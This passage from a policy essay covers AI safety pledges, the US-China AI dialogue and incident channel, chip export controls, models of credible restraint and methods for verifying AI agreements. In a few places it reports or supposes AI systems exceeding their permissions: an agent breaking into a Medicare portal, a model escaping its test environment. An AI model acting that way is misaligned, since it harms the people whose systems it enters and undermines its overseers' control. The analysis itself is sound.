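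A pledge can be good marketing and still improve what companies do. Whether it also works as a signal depends on whether a company that breaks it loses the customers or recruits it attracted. Customers rarely see how a company tests its models, so a careless company could attract and keep them with the same pledge. Employees see much more, so a researcher who joined because of a safety practice will notice if the company abandons it and can leave for a competitor. Pledges aimed at recruits should therefore be harder to fake than those aimed at customers, as long as staff are free to speak and have a better employer to move to.

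*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests that regulators look for signals closely tied to robust assurances of good behaviour. It also notes that even well-intentioned companies may be unable to afford better practices when their competitors do not adopt them. A regulator can reduce this disadvantage by requiring the practices of every company. Following them would then no longer distinguish careful companies from careless ones, but the public may care more about safe products than about knowing which companies are sincere.

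The other criticism is that pledges delay regulation, because a government that already has a promise feels less need for a law. Companies agreed to follow the White House commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force, so they were a temporary substitute for law from the start. Congress had still passed no such law when Amodei set out his principles more than three years later, although many other things could explain that.

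Anthropic responds that voluntary frameworks helped bring about regulation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and California, New York and the European Union later required such frameworks. The order of events supports this claim, and legislators can more easily require a document that several companies already produce. This sequence also means that the companies wrote the first versions of the documents that these rules now require.

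Observers can learn more from how a company lobbies than from either argument. A company that publishes a safety promise and then opposes a law that would enforce it probably values the freedom to break it. Anthropic has asked legislators to apply safety duties to more of its own models, at some cost to itself. Asking for penalties large enough to matter to a company of its size would be a stronger signal, because a developer that meant to keep its promises would expect to pay them rarely and so would have less reason to object than one that didn't.

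## What have the United States and China told each other about AI?

A company may be fined at home for breaking a safety promise, but no court can fine the United States or China for breaking a promise to the other, so each has to judge how credible the other's statements are. Their officials have discussed AI face to face since 2024. Outsiders know about these talks mainly from the two governments' separate published accounts, which do not always agree.

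### Geneva and the nuclear statement

American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months after their governments had recognised the need for them. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, called the results "modest" in *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The two sides issued no joint statement. American officials said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on their country's AI industry. Both governments had made these complaints before and would have made them whatever their intentions, so the complaints were little evidence of what either government intended.

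In the next exchange, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a sentence both governments could publish, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither government had to change much to make this promise. American policy had required human control since 2022, and China's leaders have always kept their nuclear weapons under tight central command. A government that secretly planned to automate its launch decisions could have made the same promise, since neither country lets the other inspect its nuclear command systems.

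Still, China had not said this before. In May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match the promise that the United States, Britain and France had already made. The United States had dropped a similar commitment from its declaration on military AI in 2023, so the Lima statement also put the United States back on record.

The statement may also have changed what each side expects of the other. In a hypothetical case, a government fears that a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they respond. Keeping humans in control of its launch decision is worth 10 to it if its rival does the same, but only 2 if the rival has automated and can strike faster. Automating the decision is worth 6 whatever the rival does. This government keeps humans in control if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do so. A statement that raises its estimate from 45% to 55%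 therefore changes its decision, even though it is weak evidence.

In this example, a government planning to automate would gain nothing by lying, because automation is worth 6 to it either way. If it would benefit from a slower rival, there would be the same reason to doubt its promise as the stag hunters' promises.

The Lima wording covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the systems that inform that decision. Both governments could keep their promise and still use an AI system that wrongly reported incoming missiles, which might leave a president only minutes to respond.

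### One agreement, two texts

US and Chinese trade negotiators discussed AI the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington of 23 to 25 September 2026. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who also negotiates with China over tariffs, focused on creating a channel for reporting AI incidents.

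The White House published the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its version the next day in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of eight. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI.

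| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

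The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use President Trump's term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese text doesn't use it. Chinese officials probably raised no objection to Trump's term and kept using their own. If the leaders did agree on the term, China ignored the agreement within a day. The difference may not matter, since Trump treats the two terms as synonyms. But neither text defines an incident, and an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that an ordinary AI system had caused it.

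China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The American passage on AI contains no such promise. Beijing can't easily hold Washington to a commitment that only Chinese officials have announced, so the safest guide to what the two governments accept is the wording that both published, which covers a dialogue, a rough date and a channel.

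### Did the November round take place?

Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and the channel, according to Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). On 10 November he said the two sides expected to compare how they test advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

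Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's account, reproduced by Xiong (2026) in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, mentions neither a session of the AI dialogue nor progress on the channel. Five days later, a photo caption above Gilad Abiri's article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December.

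Both governments had advertised the November round, so they would probably have publicised it if it had taken place. An observer who had thought a session 60% likely, and expected the governments to announce a completed session 80% of the time, should lower that estimate to 23% after hearing no announcement. Officials may still have met privately, or Washington may count the leaders' meeting as the promised exchange.

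The only result either side announced was a promise about military AI. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview he described the agreement differently, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

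A drone that chose and destroyed a single truck by itself would break the first promise but not the second, as long as a general had ordered the offensive. Almost any armed force could keep the second promise without changing any of its weapons.

The Chinese account of the meeting omits the military agreement. Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xi has said this often, so China would have lost little by confirming a military version of it. The omission suggests either that the leaders agreed on something vaguer than Bessent described, or that Beijing did not want others to quote the promise back to it. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

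American conduct also gives China reason to believe the narrower version. On the day Bessent described the agreement, American diplomats in Geneva were still opposing a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

### What an incident channel can carry

Neither government wants an accident to start a conflict, so each has reason to believe a prompt warning from the other. Some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

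Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their original hotline, a teleprinter link, in June 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. They first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. A false message would have been just as easy to send, but Soviet commanders could compare this one with what the aircraft then did. If Johnson had lied, they would have found out quickly and stopped trusting the link when he next needed it.

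An AI warning may be harder to check. If the United States told China that a runaway software agent was attacking Chinese computers, Chinese engineers could confirm the attack but not that it was an accident. The message would be more believable if it helped them stop the agent, as with an army's warning about a stray drone.

In 1963 the two governments controlled the forces whose actions they might need to explain. Today private companies run most of the leading AI systems, and a government cannot warn another about an incident it does not know about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal, but Australia's government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry and the delay were similar, Chinese investigators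 would have to draw their own conclusions for three months without an explanation from the US government.

Governments will report some incidents through the channel and withhold others out of self-interest. Suppose a government loses 5 units in embarrassment and revealed secrets when it reports an accident, and would lose 50 if its rival mistook the accident for an attack. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese ministry, and there is a 40% chance that China would notice and suspect an attack, the expected loss from silence is 20. That is more than 5, so the United States reports the accident. If a model escapes from its test environment but stays inside its developer's network, that chance may be only 2%. The expected loss from silence is then 1, so the United States says nothing.

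The escape might have taught Chinese engineers more about controlling their own models than the break-in would have. The two governments would need to agree on a duty to report such incidents, because neither gains enough from reporting voluntarily. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued for such a duty in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the November talks to settle which incidents the two sides must report, how quickly, what information they must share and what happens if one fails to. It also said the arrangement could not remain a verbal promise.

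The two governments had not publicly settled any of this before the Shenzhen meeting. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that they had not said who would staff the channel. Staffing matters because China has left American calls unanswered before. Its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. In September 2026 the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but gave no date.

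Regular test messages would be a cheap way to show that somebody is there. Washington and Moscow tested their hotline every hour.

### What chip controls tell China

The United States has also sent costly signals. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports to China of the advanced chips used to train and run AI models, and American chipmakers have lost sales as a result. Chinese companies could get round the rules by renting computing power from overseas data centres with chips they were not allowed to import. A new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

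That rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two leaders holding hands and briefly hugging. The rule is better evidence of American policy than the hug, because it takes money from American companies and computing power from Chinese ones. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

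The rule is good evidence that the United States wants to stay ahead in AI, but much weaker evidence of why. A government might accept the lost sales just to keep the best chips away from China's armed forces, or it might accept them to hold back China's whole economy. Say a Chinese analyst thinks the two motives are equally likely, and expects a government with the economic motive to adopt such a rule 90% of the time and one with the military motive 60% of the time. The rule would then raise the analyst's estimate of the economic motive from 50% to 60%. Repeated tightening would raise it further, even if every American official involved cared only about military uses.

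Relaxing the controls doesn't necessarily reassure China either.

| American act | What Washington may mean | How Beijing may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting chips | "We are denying you military advantages" | The United States wants to keep China poor and weak |
| Licensing older chips | "We are not trying to cripple your industry" | Washington has given in to pressure, wants something in return, or hopes to keep China dependent |

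In July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said America wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. His remarks confirmed one of the Chinese fears that the sale might have eased. The Financial Times reported the next month that Chinese leaders had found the remarks insulting, and that regulators had then discouraged companies from buying the chip on offer.

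That December Trump said Nvidia could sell China a better chip, the H200, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The condition made the decision look commercial. When a government lifts a security restriction for a share of the sales, a rival may conclude that the restriction was always negotiable. The rival may then ask the government to loosen more restrictions in return for cooperation on safety, especially when the same officials negotiate both.

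In November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy with a licence. Bessent said they had ordered few while China built up its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". If he is right, buying Chinese chips means accepting slower progress now for independence later. Accepting that tradeoff makes China's determination to do without American chips more believable. It also suggests that Beijing expects the United States to tighten the controls again, and it reduces what Washington can gain by offering to loosen them.

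In 2025 China responded to American tariffs with painful export controls of its own on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the White House was still trying to restore normal shipments in September 2026. American officials could read the controls as retaliation or as preparation for a longer economic conflict, much as Chinese officials have to guess the purpose of the chip rules.

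The United States could make its claim that export controls have a narrow military purpose more believable by approving exports that a hostile government would refuse. For example, it could license advanced chips for Chinese hospitals, with checks to stop anyone moving them elsewhere. Congress might object. In early December it was considering stricter controls in the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026). Chinese officials therefore have to consider whether Congress would overturn a president's concession.

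### Who speaks for each country?

Trump has repeatedly dismissed the dangers that his officials discuss with China. ChinaTechNews.com reported that he called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he rejected those calls a week after agreeing to the dialogue, while announcing a voluntary accord with American companies. EconoTimes's *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that he spoke against global AI regulation in Shenzhen.

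Bessent has said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But in the interview in which he praised the military agreement, he also called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against them.

The president and his treasury secretary contradict each other less than they seem to. Unlike an international rule, a warning channel doesn't limit American developers, so someone who mainly wants to beat China could accept the channel and refuse the rule. China should therefore expect the United States to answer an urgent message, but should not expect it to agree to slow down.

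The rhetoric could still damage the channel. A Chinese official deciding whether to report an accident may worry that Washington will use the report as proof that Chinese models are dangerous, and that fear discourages honest reporting. Reports from American companies carry a similar risk, because Beijing could quote them to argue that the United States can't control its own technology.

Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that the federal government might move slowly and that California could build trust with China first. California regulates many of the leading AI companies, so its laws matter to Chinese observers. But the state does not conduct foreign policy, and its cooperation would be poor evidence of what the president intends.

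China's officials contradict one another less often in public, partly because the Communist Party controls what they say. In October Wang Yi said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). On 3 November the economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). Later that month *Qiushi* published its warning about human survival.

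Chinese companies were meanwhile racing to catch up. In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and claimed that it rivalled the best American models, Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its latest model's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored only 33%, so an American official could cite the release as evidence that Moonshot gave up some capability or that its models had become much better at hacking.

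China may pass AI safety laws to make sure that its companies' models obey the Party, while still wanting those companies to build the strongest models in the world. Its plans for legislation are fairly good evidence that it will regulate AI at home. They are little evidence of whether it would accept limits negotiated with the United States, because those limits would have to restrain its companies even when the Party was satisfied with them.

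### A first step or a substitute?

Optimists can point out that governments usually start with the easy parts. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Abiri proposed that the dialogue next address what developers must do before they release a system. The two sides already expect to compare testing methods, so they could then develop a shared minimum test.

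The hotline offers some support for this view. Less than two months after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to it, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But the three countries had been negotiating over tests for years, so the hotline may have been a result of better relations rather than the cause of the treaty. The hotline also did not stop the arms race. The Soviet nuclear stockpile grew almost tenfold between 1963 and 1986.

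Pessimists fear that the dialogue will take the place of limits on AI. A leader facing demands to restrain AI companies can say that talks with the other side are under way, and both governments get credit for acting responsibly without having to delay a model. The record so far gives this argument some support. The Geneva talks produced little, and two years later the governments again announced the start of a dialogue. Its first promised round then passed without a public result. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the new chip restrictions to test even the present goodwill.

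The channel has some value under either interpretation, because it could prevent a war over an accident even if the two countries compete as hard as before. But that benefit depends on details that nobody has published, and it would not show that either government is moving towards limits.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Another statement about human control would add almost nothing to the ones they have already made. A list of incidents that each side must report within a fixed number of hours would be more informative, because a government that broke the rule would have to explain itself to the other. The first report of an accident that a government could easily have hidden would be even stronger evidence of good faith, because a government that wanted the reporting channel only for appearances would have kept quiet.

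## Could a state with far stronger AI credibly promise restraint?

Suppose the United States were about to build AI powerful enough to let it disarm China or wreck China's economy without suffering much in return. China might attack American data centres first, even at some risk of nuclear war. The United States would therefore gain a great deal by convincing China that it meant no harm. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how it could do so.

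A state has a decisive strategic advantage if it could get its way by every kind of power and stay in that position indefinitely. "Trampling" means using that advantage to threaten another country's survival, and restraint means choosing not to do so even when it would be easy. Nobody knows whether AI can bring such an advantage, but a rival may fear it anyway, and American companies give it some reason to. In a 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" in frontier AI. It added that the lead would help efforts to work with Chinese experts on AI safety. A Chinese military planner would probably pay more attention to the lead than to the offer of cooperation.

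*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that a rival would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss the danger as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the other side's AI programme. A government also seems unlikely to attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

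### Why more power makes a promise harder to believe

Patell and Guest model the problem as a game between a leading state and its rival. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to trample the rival. War gives each side a payoff of −*c*. Trampling gives an aggressive leader *V*_D and a restrained one 0, and it gives the rival −*V*_B, where *V*_B is greater than *c*. With neither war nor trampling, both sides get 0.

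The leading state makes its promise before it has the power to break it, which creates two difficulties. A penalty that looks enormous today may look trivial once AI has made that state far richer and stronger. The state's present conduct is also weak evidence of what it would do once no other country could resist it.

The other difficulty is the type shift, meaning that leaders and their aims change. Even if the rival is certain that today's leader is restrained, there is some chance *p* that an aggressive one will be in charge when the advantage arrives. The rival holds back only if

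*p* ≤ *c*/*V*_B.

Suppose a rival would lose 20 units of value by going to war and 100 by being dominated. It will tolerate up to a 20% chance of domination before it prefers war. If a restrained government has a 5% chance each year of turning permanently aggressive, the cumulative chance exceeds 20% in the fifth year. The rival may also expect power to corrupt the stronger state's officials, since no official has ever held so much.

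### Why an expensive gesture fails

A burden that honest and dishonest senders both bear can distinguish them only if the honest ones gain more from being trusted, but here they gain less. Suppose war would leave the leading state 10 units worse off, and dominating its rival would be worth 10 units to it if it were aggressive. If the rival believes the promise of restraint, a restrained state gains 10 by avoiding war. An aggressive state also avoids war and can then dominate its rival, so it gains 20.

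| Sunk cost | Restrained leader (belief worth 10) | Aggressive leader (belief worth 20) | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 20 − 5 = 15 | Both |
| 15 | 10 − 15 = −5 | 20 − 15 = 5 | Only the aggressive leader |
| 25 | 10 − 25 = −15 | 20 − 25 = −5 | Neither |

Patell and Guest prove that no sunk cost can separate a restrained leading state from an aggressive one in their model, because the aggressive state will accept any such cost that the restrained one will. At a cost of 15, the gesture would even be suspicious, because only a leader that planned to use its advantage would find it worthwhile. Patell and Guest also prove that installment costs cannot separate the two types, since these, like sunk costs, fall on the leader whatever it does.

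Tied hands and reducible costs are more promising because a leader that keeps its word can avoid the first and recover the second. The next table sets each kind of cost at 12 and shows what an aggressive leader would do once it had the advantage.

| Kind of cost | Payoff from trampling | Payoff from holding back | Choice if trampling is worth 10 | Choice if trampling is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
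| Sunk | 10 − 12 = −2 | −12 | Tramples | Tramples |
| Installment | 10 − 12 = −2 | −12 | Tramples | Tramples |
| Tied hands | 10 − 12 = −2 | 0 | Holds back | Tramples |
| Reducible | 10 − 12 = −2 | 0 | Holds back | Tramples |

With tied hands or a reducible cost, an aggressive leader holds back as long as the penalty is at least as large as *V*_D. Both types make the promise, so the rival can't tell which one it faces, but it doesn't need to because both will keep their word. The last column shows the power shift. If the advantage turns out to be worth 100, a penalty of 12 is too small to hold an aggressive leader back.

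A tied-hands signal can reveal the leader's type in one special case. An aggressive leader might be so afraid of its rival catching up that it would rather fight now than hold an advantage it could not use. It would then refuse to bind itself, which would reveal that it is aggressive. In the model, the rival responds by attacking, so revealing the leader's type causes the war that the signal was supposed to prevent.

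A penalty large enough to restrain a dominant state is hard to find. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings over trade or alliances, and a dominant state may no longer need those dealings. Patell and Guest think some cost would remain, because the United States might be worse off ruling as a tyrant than outgrowing its rivals peacefully, but they doubt this cost would be enough by itself.

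A reducible cost, such as a deposit, works even if nobody cares about the leader's reputation. But a leader that pays a deposit and is attacked anyway loses the deposit and also bears the cost of the war, for a total loss of 22 in this example. It would want to know beforehand that the rival would accept the deposit as reassurance.

### Diplomacy, rules for models and new laws

American diplomats could explain their government's aims and emphasise uses of AI that would benefit China, such as curing diseases. Regular meetings would give China some evidence of whether those aims were changing. Patell and Guest treat diplomacy mainly as a way to negotiate stronger measures, because private assurances are cheap talk. The United States also might not learn that China disbelieved its assurances until China attacked.

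Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave, and train the model to follow it. The model would then refuse to help an official overthrow a foreign government. But such training often fails, and anyone who holds the model's weights can cheaply undo it. China would have to trust that the Pentagon was not using a version without the limits.

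Engineers could build limits into AI chips, but this technology may take several years to develop. Even a model with no obvious military skills could do scientific research that led to new weapons.

Changes to American institutions would make it harder for a president to act alone. Under the War Powers Resolution, presidents must report to Congress within 48 hours of starting hostilities and end them within 60 days unless Congress approves. A state with a decisive advantage might need only a few hours to achieve its aims. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about any "significant armed conflict", but it covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by software and drones might meet neither condition.

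Patell and Guest recommend closing such gaps, including the exceptions that let a president hide covert action from most of Congress. They also suggest that the Pentagon give up its power to share details of secret AI weapons with only a few legislators and their staff. Such a law would be fairly good evidence of restraint, because a president who wanted to act unchecked would oppose it. But a later Congress could repeal it. A new rule about secret AI weapons might also persuade China that such weapons were close, and so speed up the arms race.

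The president could appoint military leaders with long records of caution. Foreign governments might not notice, though, and an official who was cautious when other countries could retaliate might behave differently when they couldn't.

### Putting something valuable in another country's hands

In an escrow arrangement, the United States would give a third party something valuable, which it would forfeit if it attacked. The simplest version would be money returned on a set date, but an aggressive government could wait to get the money back and attack the next day. Even so, the delay might give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

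Patell and Guest think AI chips would make a better deposit. The United States could keep a large number of its chips in a country it did not control and use them over a network. It would never need them back, so the deposit could last indefinitely. If the United States attacked, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

The state would still have to value its deposit more than world domination. A government that expects AI to make chips plentiful might accept losing those it had deposited abroad. Patell and Guest suggest, speculatively, that the deposit could grow with the economy or consist of things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as historical artefacts. An aggressive government seems unlikely to give up world domination to save artefacts. A dominant state might also take its deposit back by force, although it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

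Another proposal would make the punishment automatic. If sensors detected an American first strike, for example, a switch would cut power to the military's main data centres. The Iran nuclear agreement had a similar mechanism, under which UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in 2025, but Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force. A physical switch would not depend on governments' cooperation, but a false alarm could cripple American defences, and a rival would have a strong motive to cause one.

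### Removing the option altogether

A foreclosure guarantee would make it impossible or nearly impossible for the United States to trample its rivals. Unlike a penalty, which has to outweigh the temptation, a true guarantee works no matter how great the temptation becomes, so it would solve both the power shift and the type shift. The United States could guarantee that its AI lacked the necessary abilities, or that the AI would refuse to use them regardless of who gave the order.

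*Demonstrating Restraint* also considers "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Their owner might fake an attack to release them, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. A weapon that switches itself off outside its own country's territory would be easier to trust, because it only has to detect its location. Shields would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the arsenal.

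Patell and Guest have serious doubts about foreclosure. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. An AI that helps with ordinary science may produce inventions useful in war, so a strict guarantee would have to forbid much valuable research. An AI that obeys its limits could also help build a successor without them. Developers might try to make every generation pass its limits to the next, but this could stop them from correcting a model whose goals had gone wrong. Someone could also use the same method to make harmful principles permanent.

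Even a true guarantee would not reassure a rival that could not check it.

### What inspectors would have to establish

China would need to know that every powerful American AI system it was aware of obeyed the limits, and that there were no others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides each of these claims in two.

| What inspectors must check | How a state could cheat |
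|---|---|
| The work that a data centre declares is the work it did | Describe one model and train another |
| That work follows the rules | Declare it honestly and hope that inspectors miss the violation |
| Known data centres do no undeclared work | Fit secret training between permitted jobs |
| No large data centres are hidden | Build one that nobody knows about |

A sensible state that wants to cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching each of three kinds of violation but only a 15% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state will hide a data centre, and the whole system will have only about a 15% chance of catching it.

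Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks. Harack, Trager and colleagues consider similar tools in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). The table combines both groups' estimates.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of their work for confidential analysis | Some chips have basic versions, but states could probably defeat them; new features would take years to spread |
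| Network taps | Devices copy the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declaration | Engineers might build them after several months of focused work, but had yet to test them against a determined state |
| Sensors | Instruments measure electricity use and other physical signs of activity | Similar to network taps |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Nearly ready, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
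| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple and familiar, but staff may lie |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications reveal hidden activity | Already in use, but hard for third parties to confirm |

Whistleblowers are most useful against large projects. If 200 people know about a secret data centre and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 87%. If only 20 know, the chance falls to 18%. A state could lower these chances by choosing loyal staff or threatening their families.

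Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres do, but probably could within a few years of serious effort. They assumed unfavourable conditions, including that developers could train a large model across many small sites. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where they expected only limited verification even after five years of work.

One proposed design tries to avoid the trade-off between inspection and security that has blocked other arms-control agreements. Each data centre would regularly publish a digital fingerprint of its models, code and data. Inspectors would later choose some of this material for testing, and its owner would send it in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that China and the United States had both helped build and guard. Computers there would confirm that the material matched the fingerprint, run the agreed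 tests and release only the result. China could then learn that an American model had passed, but would not see the model itself. Both countries would have to trust the neutral site's hardware, so they would need to inspect it together.

### How much did verification improve in 2026?

Engineers have made progress on monitoring chips whose location inspectors know. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one AI chip and recorded the current it drew during normal work. Using this recording, the monitor detected all 188 episodes in which the chip did secret training between permitted jobs. It could fail without warning if the operator secretly ran training while inspectors made the original recording. The test also used only one chip and a small model, whereas a real data centre has many thousands of chips.

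*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method that would fingerprint all data entering or leaving a data centre, without requiring both countries to trust the same processor. Inspectors could attach equipment at the one point where the data centre connects to the outside world, instead of opening every server.

The improvements do much less to reveal hidden data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, because these sites need unusually large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips looks much like a hospital or a hotel from above, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. If a state concealed its equipment, inspectors could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Public records connect 15.7 million of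 the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for.

A site of that size could train a strong model, so a cheating state would not need one as large as the best-known data centres. Running at 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100 chips would need a little under ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 would need about a month. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A secret programme would also need chips for experiments, so training time alone understates the work.

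Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate for satellites relies on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Tracking new chips from the factory would also help, since only a few companies can make them. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* examines ways to confirm a chip's location so that American officials can catch smugglers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that such checks would let governments test methods that a later international agreement could use. But China may be reluctant to adopt tools that the United States developed to keep chips from it.

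New security features inside chips are furthest from use. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most useful for a treaty were the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. If companies had started in December 2026, these chips would have become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. In its essay, Anthropic envisioned a large American lead years earlier, by 2028.

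Few people work on these problems. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers who do. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government and industry form a consortium to develop verification tools and build a fully verifiable data centre. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo argues that the US and China could slow down without trusting each other blindly. Amodo makes verification hardware, so it would benefit if they took this advice, and it hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment. In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of what the two countries could verify together. Their cooperation shows that experts from both sides can discuss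 the subject, but it doesn't commit either government to anything.

A state that wanted to show restraint could fund the development of inspection methods now. If the United States built a data centre that Chinese experts could inspect, China would learn little about any hidden American sites. But an aggressive government would have more reason than a restrained one to refuse such a project, because the methods developed there could later expose its own activities.

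### Is restraint the right strategy?

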